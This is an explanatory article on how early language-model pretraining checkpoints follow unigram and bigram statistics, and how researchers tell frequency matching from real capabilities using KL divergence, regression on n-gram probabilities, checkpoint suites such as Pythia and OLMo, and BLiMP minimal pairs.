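# Pitfalls of Drawing Conclusions from Early Pretraining Checkpoints

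## Background: checkpoints, n-grams and learning curves

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next piece of it. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers inside the network, which start out random. In pretraining, the long first phase of building the model, a computer adjusts the weights a little at a time so that the network better predicts a very large body of text. Along the way, the training software saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints. Several groups have published series of these, known as checkpoint suites, so anyone can load a model as it stood after one adjustment and after a hundred thousand, and run the same test on both.

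People use series of checkpoints to study when a model acquires a skill or forms an internal mechanism. The earliest checkpoints are hard to use for this because their predictions mostly reflect how often words and short word sequences occur in the training text.

### Next-token prediction and loss

Text enters a model as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks drawn from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, the network computes one score for each entry in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The training text needs no labels because it already contains the right answer, which is the next token. In *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), each training sequence holds 2,049 tokens, and the targets are the same tokens shifted by one place, so one sequence yields 2,048 predictions.

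Cross-entropy loss measures the error in these predictions. At a single position, it is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 when p is 0.5, 4.61 when p is 0.01, and 0 when p is 1. A model's loss is the average over many positions. Each training step computes this average on a batch of text, calculates which direction of change in each weight would lower it, and moves every weight slightly in that direction.

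A learning curve plots the loss against training progress. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) released the *Pythia* family of models for studying training, and *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) gives loss figures for the 160-million-parameter model. A model that spread its probability evenly over the roughly 50,000 tokens of the vocabulary would have a loss of about 10.8. The real model's loss is 11.0 at step 2, slightly worse than even guessing. It falls to 7.4 at step 256, 5.4 at step 1,000 and 4.7 at step 2,000, which is only 1.4% of the way through the run. After that the curve flattens. The 70-million-parameter model's loss falls only from 4.73 to 4.60 between steps 4,000 and 8,000. Most of the improvement in loss thus happens in a small fraction of training, and much of it requires only n-gram counts.

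### Unigram and bigram models

An n-gram is a sequence of n tokens, and an n-gram model predicts the next token using only counts of these sequences in a text. A unigram model (n = 1) ignores the context and gives each token a probability equal to its share of the text. A bigram model (n = 2) gives each token a probability equal to the fraction of times it followed the preceding token in the text.

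Suppose a text of 1,000 tokens contains the word "cabinet" ten times. These invented counts are enough for both models:

| Next token | Count in the text | Unigram probability | Count after "cabinet" | Bigram probability after "cabinet" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is | 40 | 0.04 | 6 | 0.6 |
| in | 30 | 0.03 | 3 | 0.3 |
| are | 20 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.1 |
| any other token | 910 | 0.91 | 0 | 0 |

In the new sentence "The cabinet is", the loss on the last word is −ln 0.04 = 3.22 for the unigram model and −ln 0.6 = 0.51 for the bigram model. In "The keys to the cabinet are", the bigram model conditions only on "cabinet", so its loss on "are" is −ln 0.1 = 2.30, against 3.91 for the unigram model. The bigram model's loss is lower here too, but the unigram model gives "is" twice the probability of "are", and the bigram model gives it six times the probability. A model that moves from unigram to bigram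 statistics therefore gets a lower loss on "are" while favouring the wrong verb more strongly.

The sentence comes from research on grammatical agreement. He, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested it on Pythia's 1-billion-parameter model in *Learning to Read Out*. At step 1,000, the model does assign "is" the higher probability. That fits the arithmetic above, but one sentence is not enough to show that bigram counts are the reason.

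Real n-gram models need to avoid the zeros in the last column, because the loss is infinite when a token with probability zero occurs. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) uses a simple method called Stupid Backoff. If a sequence occurs in the training text, its estimate is the count of the whole sequence divided by the count of the sequence without its last word. If it never occurs, the method drops the earliest word of the context, takes the estimate for the shorter sequence and multiplies it by 0.4. In the invented text, if "was" occurs 50 times but never after "cabinet", its estimate there becomes 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02. The estimates no longer add up to 1, as the method's inventors acknowledged, but on very large texts they perform about as well as properly normalised ones.

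### KL divergence

To find out how closely a neural model follows n-gram statistics, one has to compare two sets of probabilities. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, of a model Q from a reference P is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · ln(P(x) / Q(x)),

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens x. It is the extra loss that one pays, on average, for predicting with Q when the tokens really come in the proportions P. It is zero when the two agree exactly and positive otherwise.

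Suppose a neural model assigns probability 0.45 to "is" after "cabinet", 0.25 to "in", 0.10 to "are" and 0.20 to everything else, treated as one outcome for simplicity. The divergence against the bigram model is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.45) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.25) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.1) = 0.23. The same sum against the unigram model is 1.19, so the neural model is much closer to the bigram model. The 0.23 is also the difference between the neural model's average loss (1.13) and the bigram model's (0.90) when the tokens after "cabinet" occur in exactly the bigram proportions.

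The order of P and Q matters. Reversing them makes the divergence from the bigram model in this example infinite, because the bigram model gives zero probability to tokens that the neural model gives nonzero probability. Some studies instead correlate log-probabilities, as Michaelov and colleagues do. A correlation measures whether two predictors rank words alike and in similar proportion, but it can stay high when one of them is systematically underconfident or overconfident, which KL divergence would detect.

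### The learning rate

The learning rate sets how far each step moves the weights, and developers almost never hold it constant. During warmup they raise it from near zero to a peak, because large moves from random weights can destabilise a run. They then lower it to a small final value, usually along half a cosine wave. Biderman and colleagues let Pythia's rate fall to 10% of its peak, so halfway through the decay it is still at 55%. In *Olmo 3* (2025), Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues warm up their 7-billion-parameter model for 2,000 steps to a peak of 0.0003 and also end at a tenth of the peak. The schedule affects both early and intermediate checkpoints. He and colleagues trained small models on Pythia's data with a warmup of 1,430 steps, 1% of the length of a full Pythia run. With a warmup that long, the learning rate is still rising at every checkpoint up to step 1,000. An intermediate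 checkpoint, taken partway through a longer run, has not had the small updates that end a schedule. *EvoLM* (2025) compares checkpoints taken 20 and 40 billion tokens into a 160-billion-token run with models trained through a complete schedule on 20 and 40 billion tokens. The intermediate checkpoints did consistently worse on general language tasks and on mathematics.

### The public checkpoint suites

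Researchers still turn first to Pythia to study early training. Biderman and colleagues trained models of eight sizes, each twice, once on the Pile (a public collection of English text) and once on a copy without near-duplicates. Each step uses 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 2.1 million tokens, and the full run of 143,000 steps uses about 300 billion. All sizes trained on the same data in the same order, and the group published tools that reconstruct exactly which text went into any given step. The group later retrained the suite to fix inconsistencies between sizes, and only then added checkpoints at step 0 and at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, which let researchers study the very start of training.

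A single run per model size can't show whether a result is due to the training recipe or to the random seed, which fixes the initial weights and the order of the data. Van der Wal and colleagues trained nine more seeds for each of five small Pythia models, adding 45 runs and about 7,000 checkpoints. They found training largely consistent across seeds, except for two outliers among the 410-million-parameter runs, both of which also had sudden loss spikes. Computing costs kept them from doing the same for larger models. An earlier set of GPT-2 models, from a 2021 project called Mistral, has five seeds at each of two sizes.

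Michaelov and colleagues varied the architecture in their Parc suite, which has six seeds each of a transformer (the design behind Pythia and most current language models), Mamba and RWKV. Mamba and RWKV process text without the transformer's attention mechanism. Each run lasts 4,000 small steps and covers exactly as many tokens as Pythia's first 1,000 steps, so the suite covers only early training.

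The larger and newer public runs come from the Allen Institute for AI. *OLMo* (2024) released more than 500 checkpoints, 1,000 steps apart, for models of 1 and 7 billion parameters. OLMo 2 followed with models of up to 32 billion parameters. Olmo 3, released in late 2025, has models of 7 and 32 billion parameters, pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. These models are far more capable than Pythia, but their early checkpoints are patchier. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 has public checkpoints starting at step 150. For the 1-billion-parameter model, *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) uses a separate early-training release, with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps up to step 36,000. Olmo 3 has no checkpoints between step 0 and step 1,000, by which point its 7-billion-parameter model has trained on about 4 billion tokens.

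| Suite | Sizes (parameters) | Seeds | Tokens per step | Saved steps | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 8, from 70M to 12B | 1 | 2.1M | 0; 1, 2, 4 … 512; every 1,000 to 143,000 | Biderman and colleagues |
| PolyPythias | 5, from 14M to 410M | 10, with the original run | 2.1M | as Pythia | van der Wal and colleagues |
| Parc | 130M, 160M, 169M | 6 | 0.5M | 73 checkpoints up to 4,000 | Michaelov and colleagues |
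| OLMo 2 7B, first stage | 7B | 1 | about 4M | from 150 to about 928,000 | He and colleagues |
| OLMo 2 1B, early training | 1B | 1 | about 2M | every 1,000 from 0 to 36,000 | *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* |
| Olmo 3 | 7B, 32B | 1 | 4M, 8M | 7B: 0, then from 1,000 to about 1.41 million | Ettinger and colleagues |

He and colleagues also checked whether any of the other public suites could show the changes around step 1,000, and found none suitable. TinyLlama's first intermediate checkpoint is at step 5,000, after 10 billion tokens. SmolLM3's are 40,000 steps apart. LLM360's Amber model numbers its checkpoints from 0 to 359 rather than by training step. So they added four small runs of their own, with 31 million parameters each, and published the checkpoints.

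Researchers have used these checkpoints to study a range of questions. Biderman and colleagues found that a passage's position in the training order does not affect the chance that the model memorises it. They also retrained the last stretch of some runs with mostly feminine pronouns, which lowered a measure of gender bias. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) compares the order in which skills appear across Pythia, LLM360 and two generations of OLMo, using roughly one checkpoint every 20 billion tokens (about 9,500 Pythia steps). *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) follows the shape of models' internal activations through Pythia and OLMo 2. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) uses ten OLMo 2 checkpoints to study how well a model's activations predict activity in the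 left and right halves of the brain. It finds that a difference between the two halves emerges together with the model's formal linguistic competence, its command of the rules of language. Learning dynamics also interest safety researchers. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), treats them partly as a way to forecast how models will behave.

### The n-gram regime

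Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, and Michaelov and colleagues both report that models go through an n-gram phase early in pretraining. The models' predictions are closest first to unigram statistics and then to bigram statistics, and later move away from both. Michaelov and colleagues saw this progression in all three of their architectures.

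Anyone who draws a conclusion from early checkpoints therefore has to ask which findings this regime distorts, whether about internal mechanisms, the moment a skill appears, benchmark scores or scaling, and which early behaviours are capabilities rather than frequency matching. Frequency matching means getting a result, right or wrong, by following how often tokens or short sequences occur in the training text. A capability is performance that remains when a tester removes the frequency cues, balances them or sets them against the right answer. The sentence about the keys and the cabinet is a useful test item because the bigram counts favour one verb and the grammar requires the other. Frequency effects can also appear later in training. Biderman and colleagues found that in Pythia models of 2.8 billion parameters and up, accuracy on some tasks began to track how often the relevant terms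 occur in the training text only after step 65,000, nearly halfway through the run.

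## How closely early predictions follow n-gram statistics

Researchers have measured how closely early predictions follow n-gram statistics by computing the distance between a model's predictions and those of an n-gram model, by testing the model on text generated by an n-gram model, and by correlating its probabilities for ordinary words with n-gram probabilities. With all three methods, they found that predictions follow unigram statistics first and then bigram statistics. The results are much less consistent about when each phase happens, and they provide little evidence about how the network produces its predictions.

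### Distance from unigram and bigram predictions

The finding began as a by-product of research on how children learn words. In *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, Chang and Bergen (2021) compared the order in which children and language models acquire vocabulary. They trained two transformers, GPT-2 and BERT, and two LSTMs, an older type of network that processes text one token at a time. GPT-2 and one LSTM predict a word from the words before it, while BERT and the other LSTM also use the words after it. At about 200 checkpoints, they measured each model's surprisal (its loss in bits) on 611 words from a standard checklist of early vocabulary.

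Every surprisal curve started near 14.9 bits, the surprisal of an even guess among 30,004 tokens. Many then moved towards the surprisal that a unigram model would give, even for words such as "lollipop", where this made the prediction worse. A unigram model gives any word rarer than one token in 30,004 a higher surprisal than even guessing does. It's hard to see why a network would get worse at predicting these words unless it was fitting word frequencies.

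To test that idea, they computed the KL divergence of each model's predictions from several reference distributions at randomly chosen positions in 16,000 held-out sequences. They put the reference first, as P, which keeps the result finite. In all four models, the divergence from the unigram distribution fell early in training, reached a minimum and then rose. Real text partly follows word frequencies, so any network that gets better at predicting text will move somewhat closer to the unigram distribution. But that would not explain why the divergence rose again while the predictions kept improving. For a while the models were closer to the unigram distribution than a good predictor should be, which the literature calls "overfitting" to unigrams.

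The bigram curve needs more careful interpretation, because part of its fall comes from the model learning unigram probabilities. Suppose the invented text from the previous section has a vocabulary of 500 tokens. An untrained model gives each token a probability of 0.002, and its divergence from the bigram distribution after "cabinet" is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.002) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.002) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.002) = 5.32 nats. For a model that has learned only the unigram probabilities, the divergence is less than half that, at 0.6 ln(0.6/0.04) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.03) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.02) = 2.48 nats.

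In Chang and Bergen's models, the divergence from the bigram distribution fell during the unigram phase to roughly the average divergence between the bigram and unigram distributions, which was 3.86 bits for the two models that use only the preceding words and 5.88 bits for the other two. Only the further fall, after the models had begun to leave the unigram distribution, is evidence of bigram learning. In all four models, the divergence kept falling after that point, reached a minimum, and then rose.

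A bigram phase is unsurprising in an LSTM, which receives tokens in order. GPT-2 and BERT also went through one, although their position embeddings (the vectors that encode where a token stands) start out random and nothing in their design favours the adjacent token. This suggests that the phase comes from the task of predicting text rather than from the architecture.

These curves show when a model's predictions are closest to a distribution, but even then the two can differ noticeably. The step numbers also don't transfer to other runs, because each step in this study used at most about 16,000 tokens, less than 1% of the tokens in a Pythia step.

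### Loss on text sampled from n-gram models

Belrose and colleagues changed the text instead of the reference. They counted unigrams and bigrams across the whole Pile and used the counts to generate sequences of 2,049 tokens. At each checkpoint, they measured the loss of Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters on 4,096 of these sequences. Unigram text is a random string in which every token has its usual frequency. In bigram text, each adjacent pair is plausible, but the text has no structure beyond the pair. They also generated 3-gram and 4-gram text from a subset of the Pile.

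A model that relies only on word frequencies should do about as well on unigram text as anything can, because that text preserves only word frequencies. The lowest achievable average loss is the entropy of the n-gram distribution, which is the n-gram model's loss on its own output. It is 2.89 bits per byte for unigrams and 2.04 for bigrams. Any other model's loss exceeds this floor by its KL divergence from the n-gram model, averaged over contexts that the n-gram model generated rather than contexts from real writing. A model that has learned grammar puts its probability on grammatical continuations, so its loss goes up when the text has no grammar.

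On both unigram and bigram text, the loss falls steeply to a trough somewhere between steps 64 and 256, rises by a smaller amount until about step 1,024, and then falls again. The unigram trough comes earlier than the bigram trough and at a higher loss. The 3-gram loss levels off around the same point instead of rising, and the 4-gram loss doesn't rise either.

Belrose and colleagues attribute the second fall, unlike the first, to in-context learning, by which they mean a loss that decreases over the course of a sequence. A sequence of 2,049 tokens is long enough for a model to adapt to random input. To check this, they measured Pythia-12B's loss at every token position for six checkpoints. Early in training the loss is the same at every position, so the preceding text makes no difference. Later it slowly declines along the sequence. On unigram text some decline is visible by step 1,000,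 with more after step 8,000. On bigram text it appears only after step 8,000, well after the loss curve turns down, so in-context learning may not explain the start of that fall. They describe the evidence as correlational, and six checkpoints are too few to show precisely when in-context learning begins.

The same low loss on unigram text can therefore have two different causes. At step 128, the model gives about the same probabilities whatever text comes before. At step 100,000, it gives similar probabilities because it has adapted to a context that contains no information.

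The shape of the curves seems robust. Extra seeds at four of the smaller sizes made very little difference. The group also retrained the 14-million- and 70-million-parameter models with a warmup of 14,300 steps, a tenth of a full Pythia run, and saw no consistent change in the shape, so the bump is probably not an artefact of how quickly the learning rate climbs. In the smaller models, the loss appears to rise again late in training. The group guesses that these models have too little capacity to keep the early n-gram features alongside newer ones.

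Image classifiers show a pattern similar to that of language models. Early in training they do well on synthetic images that match only the average pixel values of a class and the correlations between pixels, and later they do worse on them. A proposed explanation, the distributional simplicity bias, is that networks learn the low-order moments of their data (means, then covariances) before the higher ones. Belrose and colleagues proved that n-gram frequencies are moments too. A sequence can be written as a list of zeros and ones, with one entry for each combination of position and token. The average of a single entry is the probability of that token at that position. The average of the product of two entries is the probability that both tokens occur in their places, which for neighbouring positions is a bigram frequency. On this view, learning unigrams before bigrams is the same as learning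 means before covariances.

It is less clear that the networks are biased towards simplicity itself. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for more research on training dynamics, points out that the bias could instead be towards patterns that occur unusually often, and that low-order patterns may just happen to be common. A token always occurs at least as often as any pair that contains it, so it is hard to tell the two explanations apart from the order in which networks learn patterns in ordinary text.

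The test is also incomplete. Belrose and colleagues set two criteria for saying that a network uses low-order statistics. Removing higher-order statistics should not affect the network, and editing low-order statistics should change its output. They checked both criteria in image classifiers but only the first in language models. They also left out skip-grams, which are pairs of tokens with other tokens between them.

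### Correlation and regression on ordinary words

Text generated from n-grams is unusual input for a model, so the alternative is to keep natural text and compare the probability a model gives each word with the probability from n-gram counts. Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, did this for five runs of a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model, using a million tokens in context and n-grams of up to five tokens. The correlation between the model's surprisal and unigram surprisal peaked at around step 1,000, and the correlations with 2-, 3-, 4- and 5-gram surprisal then peaked in that order.

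The phases are visible in the text the models generate. At step 100, 99.8% of generated tokens were "the", a comma or a full stop. At step 1,000, 86.5% of completions contained the phrase "of the first". By step 10,000, the models mostly wrote coherent sentences. The five runs also resembled one another most closely at almost exactly the point when they were nearest to the unigram distribution, and the resemblance then weakened until they approached the 5-gram distribution. High agreement between seeds at an early checkpoint is therefore weak evidence that the runs have found the same solution to anything difficult, since they may only have learned the same token frequencies.

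Michaelov and colleagues applied this method to 1,418 model instances, each a particular model at a particular checkpoint. These came from Pythia and its extra seeds, the Mistral project's GPT-2 models (which the paper calls Open-GPT2) and the researchers' own Parc suite. For test items, they collected web sentences that do not occur in the models' training corpora and picked one word at random from each, always the fifth or later. The main analysis used about 78,000 items, and a check on the fit used another 39,000. For each chosen word, they computed n-gram probabilities for n from 1 to 5. They also measured its semantic similarity to the context by comparing a standard vector for the word with the average vector of the words before it.

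The correlations peaked in order of n in every model. The correlations with shorter n-grams also dropped as those with longer n-grams grew, and they dropped further in larger models. Correlations alone are hard to interpret, though, because the predictors overlap. One of their two measures of semantic similarity correlates at 0.67 to 0.69 with the log-frequency of the word, so a model that knew only frequencies would seem to be sensitive to meaning. They therefore fitted a regression at each checkpoint,

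log p(word) ≈ a + b₁ · log p₁(word) + b₂ · log p₅(word) + b₃ · similarity,

where p₁ and p₅ are the unigram and 5-gram probabilities. Each coefficient gives the effect of one heuristic with the others held fixed, and R² gives the share of the variance in the model's log-probabilities that the whole formula accounts for. The results fall into three phases:

| Phase | Unigram coefficient | 5-gram coefficient | R² |
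|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rises sharply from about zero to its peak | dips slightly below zero | climbs to between 0.86 and 0.98, depending on the model |
| 2 | falls | rises sharply | falls sharply |
| 3 | settles | settles | levels off, at 0.5 or above |

At the peak, the three heuristics almost fully predict the probability that a model assigns to a word, mostly through how common the word is. This held when the n-gram counts came from a corpus the model wasn't trained on (OpenWebText for a model trained on the Pile, or the reverse), and the fit on the held-out items was almost identical.

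The heuristics explain less than half the variance only at the very start of training, up to step 32 in most models, step 64 in the 31-million-parameter Pythia and step 128 in the 14-million-parameter one. The weights are still close to random then, and the predictions do not yet follow word frequencies or anything else, so the low R² is not a sign of early sophistication. R² then rises to a peak and falls, so a value of 0.7 can come from a model that has barely begun to learn word frequencies or from one that has moved well beyond them. The coefficients are needed to tell which.

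### When the phases occur

The evidence doesn't support a general rule for when the regime ends, so people can't simply discard all checkpoints before a known step. In Pythia, Michaelov and colleagues found that the phases generally come earlier in larger models. In Open-GPT2, however, the 345-million-parameter model goes through them later than the 117-million one. That comparison covers only two sizes, with four seeds each, but it shows that the Pythia pattern isn't general. Comparing model sizes at the same early step may therefore mean comparing models in different phases.

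Counting tokens instead of steps does not make the phases line up across models. Models trained on OpenWebText process about 0.5 million tokens per step, against about 2 million for Pythia. If the number of tokens set the timing, they would need four times as many steps as Pythia to reach each phase, but they generally need fewer. One of them has Pythia's architecture at 160 million parameters, so the architecture isn't the reason. The training text and the batch size also differ, and the study can't separate their effects.

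The GPT-2 runs that Chang and colleagues trained were most similar to a unigram model at around step 1,000, after 33 million tokens. Pythia processes that many tokens in 16 steps, when the three heuristics still explain less than half the variance in its predictions. Matching the runs by step works no better than matching them by token count, because Pythia's loss on unigram text has already reached or passed its lowest point by step 256.

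The published timings are also imprecise. Michaelov and colleagues evaluated Pythia at steps that roughly double each time (128, 256, 512, 1,000, 2,000), so a peak observed at one of these steps could have occurred almost anywhere between its neighbours. If two models peak one checkpoint apart, their true peaks could be close together or differ by nearly a factor of eight in step count. It is safer to measure the phases in the run under study, for example by plotting the model's KL divergence from unigram and bigram distributions at every available checkpoint, than to borrow a step number from another suite.

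### What a close match leaves open

R² can be high outside the n-gram regime too. After the first steps, the three heuristics explain at least half the variance at every checkpoint that Michaelov and colleagues tested, including those at the end of training in Pythia's largest models. Any good predictor would show much of this correlation, because a word that often follows a phrase in the training text will tend to follow it in new text too. The early regime is different because R² is far higher than good prediction requires, the unigram coefficient is at its peak, and R² then drops.

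However, even at the end of training, the models give common words more probability than their 5-gram counts justify, and smaller models do this more. The unigram coefficient stays above zero even though the regression includes the 5-gram probability.

R² is also an average over tens of thousands of ordinary words, so it doesn't show how a model handles a particular case. A model with an R² of 0.9 might still correctly prefer "are" in the sentence about the keys to the cabinet, and one with an R² of 0.5 might get it wrong.

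Early predictions match those of an n-gram model only roughly, even when the match is closest. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026), which studies the OPT family of models, argues that a network at this stage behaves approximately like a bigram model, but that it learns categories of words quite early and uses them where the bigram counts are missing or weak. For instance, a bigram model has almost no data on what follows a noun that is rare in training, while a network that treats the word as a noun can still give sensible probabilities. The approximation also gets worse as n grows, because the structure of language does not come in phrases of fixed length.

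None of the three measurements identifies the mechanism. As Chang and colleagues note, a model can reach the same surprisal at different points in training with different internal strategies. A mechanism can also persist after the behaviour that revealed it has faded. In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) froze the weights of Pythia and GPT-2 models and searched for a small subset that would reproduce bigram predictions with most of the other weights set to zero. The surprisals of fully trained models correlate with bigram surprisals at only 0.58 to 0.74, but those of the subnetworks inside them correlate at 0.96 or more. In the 1-billion-parameter Pythia, 0.17% of the weights are enough.

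The subnetworks in that model reproduce bigrams best at around step 4,000, more than 2,000 steps after the full model's predictions were closest to bigrams, and they are still there at step 143,000. Anyone who looked only at the output would conclude that the model had moved past bigrams, while part of it was still getting better at reproducing them. The search also finds such subnetworks in untrained models, although they fit less well, so their existence alone proves little. Removing them from a trained model drastically worsens its predictions, which is stronger evidence that they matter.

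Unigram statistics persist in a similar way. The last operation in a language model multiplies an internal vector by the unembedding matrix W, which has one row for each token, to get the scores that go into the softmax. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, found a single vector d for which softmax(Wd) is close to the unigram distribution. In Pythia models from 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters it is absent at step 0. The error in the match drops to about a tenth of its starting value within a few hundred steps and is near zero within a few thousand. Because any internal vector splits into a part along d and a remainder, the model's prediction takes the form

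p(w | context) ∝ p_unigram(w)^λ · L(w),

where L(w) depends on the context and λ measures how heavily the prediction leans on word frequency. At λ = 1 the frequencies have full weight, and at λ = 0 they have none.

In trained Llama models, λ is high at the start of a passage and falls as coherent text accumulates. When the tokens are shuffled, it stays high throughout. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, it falls below zero on long passages, which lowers the predicted probability of common words. A fully trained model can therefore produce frequency-like predictions on short or scrambled prompts while making much better ones on normal text, so a test that uses such prompts could make a late checkpoint look like an early one. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) similarly reports that at Pythia's final checkpoint, probes can still read unigram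 log-probability from the activations more easily than any of the longer n-gram statistics tested.

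## Testing whether a behaviour is frequency matching or a capability

A close average fit to n-gram statistics doesn't explain why a model got a particular sentence right, so researchers need to test one behaviour at a time. They can compare the model with an n-gram model, choose items where the more frequent option is wrong, or control for frequency statistically. Each test rules out only some forms of frequency matching.

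### A worked example

Take the invented 1,000-token text again, in which "is" occurs 40 times and "are" 20 times. After "cabinet", "is" occurs six times and "are" once. Suppose the text also contains "cabinets", "key" and "keys" ten times each. After "cabinets", "are" occurs six times and "is" once. After "key", "is" occurs five times and "are" once, and after "keys" it is the other way round. The two n-gram models then choose these verbs:

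| Sentence so far | Right verb | Unigram choice | Bigram choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The key … | is | is (right) | is, 5 to 1 (right) |
| The keys … | are | is (wrong) | are, 5 to 1 (right) |
| The key to the cabinet … | is | is (right) | is, 6 to 1 (right) |
| The keys to the cabinet … | are | is (wrong) | is, 6 to 1 (wrong) |
| The key to the cabinets … | is | is (right) | are, 6 to 1 (wrong) |
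| The keys to the cabinets … | are | is (wrong) | are, 6 to 1 (right) |

A bigram model can predict the verb in "The keys are" from the counts for "keys" alone. In "The keys to the cabinet are", it predicts the wrong verb because it uses the counts for "cabinet". It scores 67% on all six sentences without any information about which noun is the subject, and it would score 100% on a test of only the first two.

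A 5-gram model predicts each word from the four before it, so it could correctly follow "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" if "keys to the cabinet are" was common enough in its training text. Whether a sentence can distinguish knowledge of grammar from n-gram counts therefore depends on the length of the n-grams and on the training text.

### Scoring an n-gram model on the same items

The easiest test is to run an n-gram model on the same items as the neural model. If the neural model does no better, its score is not evidence that it has learned more than local counts.

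BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019), is the best-known set of grammatical test items. It has 67 sets of 1,000 minimal pairs, generated from templates and covering twelve areas of English grammar. A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher total probability than the ungrammatical one, so guessing scores 50%. The original paper included a 5-gram baseline. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues, 2023) added weaker baselines and compared them with BabyBERTa, a small transformer trained on speech to and around children.

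| System | Training text | BLiMP accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-gram, words | 3.1 billion tokens of Gigaword | 61.2% | Warstadt and colleagues |
| LSTM | 83 million tokens of Wikipedia | 69.8% | Warstadt and colleagues |
| GPT-2, 774M | about 8 billion tokens of web text | 81.5% | Warstadt and colleagues |
| Individual people | – | 88.6% | Warstadt and colleagues |
| 5-gram, words | child-directed speech | 50.7% | Vázquez Martínez and colleagues |
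| 5-gram, parts of speech | child-directed speech | 37.9% | Vázquez Martínez and colleagues |
| BabyBERTa | child-directed speech | 60.7% | Vázquez Martínez and colleagues |
| Hand-written rules | none | 84.35% | Vázquez Martínez and colleagues |

Warstadt and colleagues concluded from the 5-gram's low score that local co-occurrence statistics alone probably can't solve BLiMP. That is fair for the benchmark as a whole, but the 5-gram's scores vary widely between sets. The Gigaword 5-gram scores 79.5% on irregular verb forms ("Aaron broke the unicycle" against "Aaron broken the unicycle") and 36.9% on ellipsis. It scores 57.2% on extraction islands (phrases that a question word cannot move out of), above the LSTM's 46.6%. A neural model's scores therefore need a separate baseline for each set.

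The 2023 re-examination found that many sets were too easy. In four of the six subject–verb sets, the verb comes right after its noun, so bigram counts are enough, and the group considers about half of all the BLiMP sets similarly uninformative. On about a third of the 67 sets, a 5-gram model trained on words or on parts of speech outscored BabyBERTa, which was trained on the same speech. The group also wrote a simple rule for each set, such as "choose the shorter sentence" or "choose the sentence without 'ever'". These rules beat GPT-2 overall and were perfect on 14 sets. The group had seen the items when it wrote the rules, so their success is not evidence that a network would find them in training, but it does show that a high score is possible without any representation of sentence structure.

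Newer benchmarks still include an n-gram baseline. In *BLiMPPI* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for polarity items (words like "ever" that need a negative or similar context), 5-gram models average 63.2%. In Persian, the 5-gram models score below chance while neural models do better, and that gap is more convincing evidence of a capability than a high neural score alone.

A low n-gram score does not by itself rule out frequency matching, though, because the baseline may have too little text or the wrong kind, as the gap between 61.2% and 50.7% suggests. For a checkpoint, the fairest baseline counts n-grams in the model's own training data and uses the same tokens. Even then, the model could be using a shortcut that isn't an n-gram, like the rule about sentence length.

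### Splitting items by which answer is frequent

The next test is to score the items where the frequent answer is right separately from those where it is wrong. In the worked example, the bigram model gets all four sentences where its counts favour the right answer and neither of the other two. Another model might get two thirds of each group right. Both would score 67% overall, but only the bigram model's score depends entirely on the counts.

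A score well below 50% on two-way choices is especially useful because it means the model is following a cue that leads to the wrong answer. A model that had learned nothing relevant would score about 50%. In the child-speech experiments, BabyBERTa scores 69% and 60% on two sets where a regular noun is next to its verb. When a noun of the opposite grammatical number comes between them, it scores 29% and 36%, close to the 5-gram model's 26% and 28%. BabyBERTa seems to be matching the verb to the nearest noun, at least much of the time. The larger models that Warstadt and colleagues tested also lose accuracy when such a noun intervenes (GPT-2 loses 22 points), but they stay above chance.

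Some pairs of BLiMP sets require opposite choices, which makes it easy to tell frequency matching from a capability. In one pair, the grammatical sentence needs "that" in the first set ("Brett knew that the waiters found the keys") and a question word in the second ("Brett knew what many waiters found"). The child-speech 5-gram scores 77.2% on the first set and 22.7% on the second. The average is almost exactly 50%, as expected from a fixed preference for "that". BabyBERTa scores 90.9% and 29.1%, an average of 60%. Anyone who looked only at the 90.9% would conclude that the model had learned the construction.

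Passing both halves doesn't prove that a model represents structure, because the rule "agree with the first noun" also gets all six sentences in the worked example right. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues point out that this rule would also work for BLiMP's intervening-noun sets, although they did not score it. A better item is "In the drawer, the keys to the cabinet are", where the subject is plural but the first noun and the nearest noun are both singular.

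Whole-sentence scoring can also let a model pass by matching frequencies. BLiMP compares the probabilities of whole sentences, including the words after the verb. Suppose that "numerous" follows "are" four times out of 20 in the invented text and follows "is" once out of 40. For "The keys to the cabinet are numerous", the bigram model's probability for the last two words is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, compared with 0.6 × 0.025 = 0.015 for "is numerous". The model gets the pair right even though it gives the wrong verb six times the probability of the right one. Comparing only the verbs avoids this. Warstadt and colleagues call this the one-prefix method and found that it usually agrees with whole-sentence scoring on average, but not for every model and construction.

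### Rare, matched and invented words

A tester can also keep the grammar and change the words. If the words that distinguish the two sentences are equally common, unigram counts favour neither. If the nouns are rare or invented, the training text contains few or no bigrams that could help.

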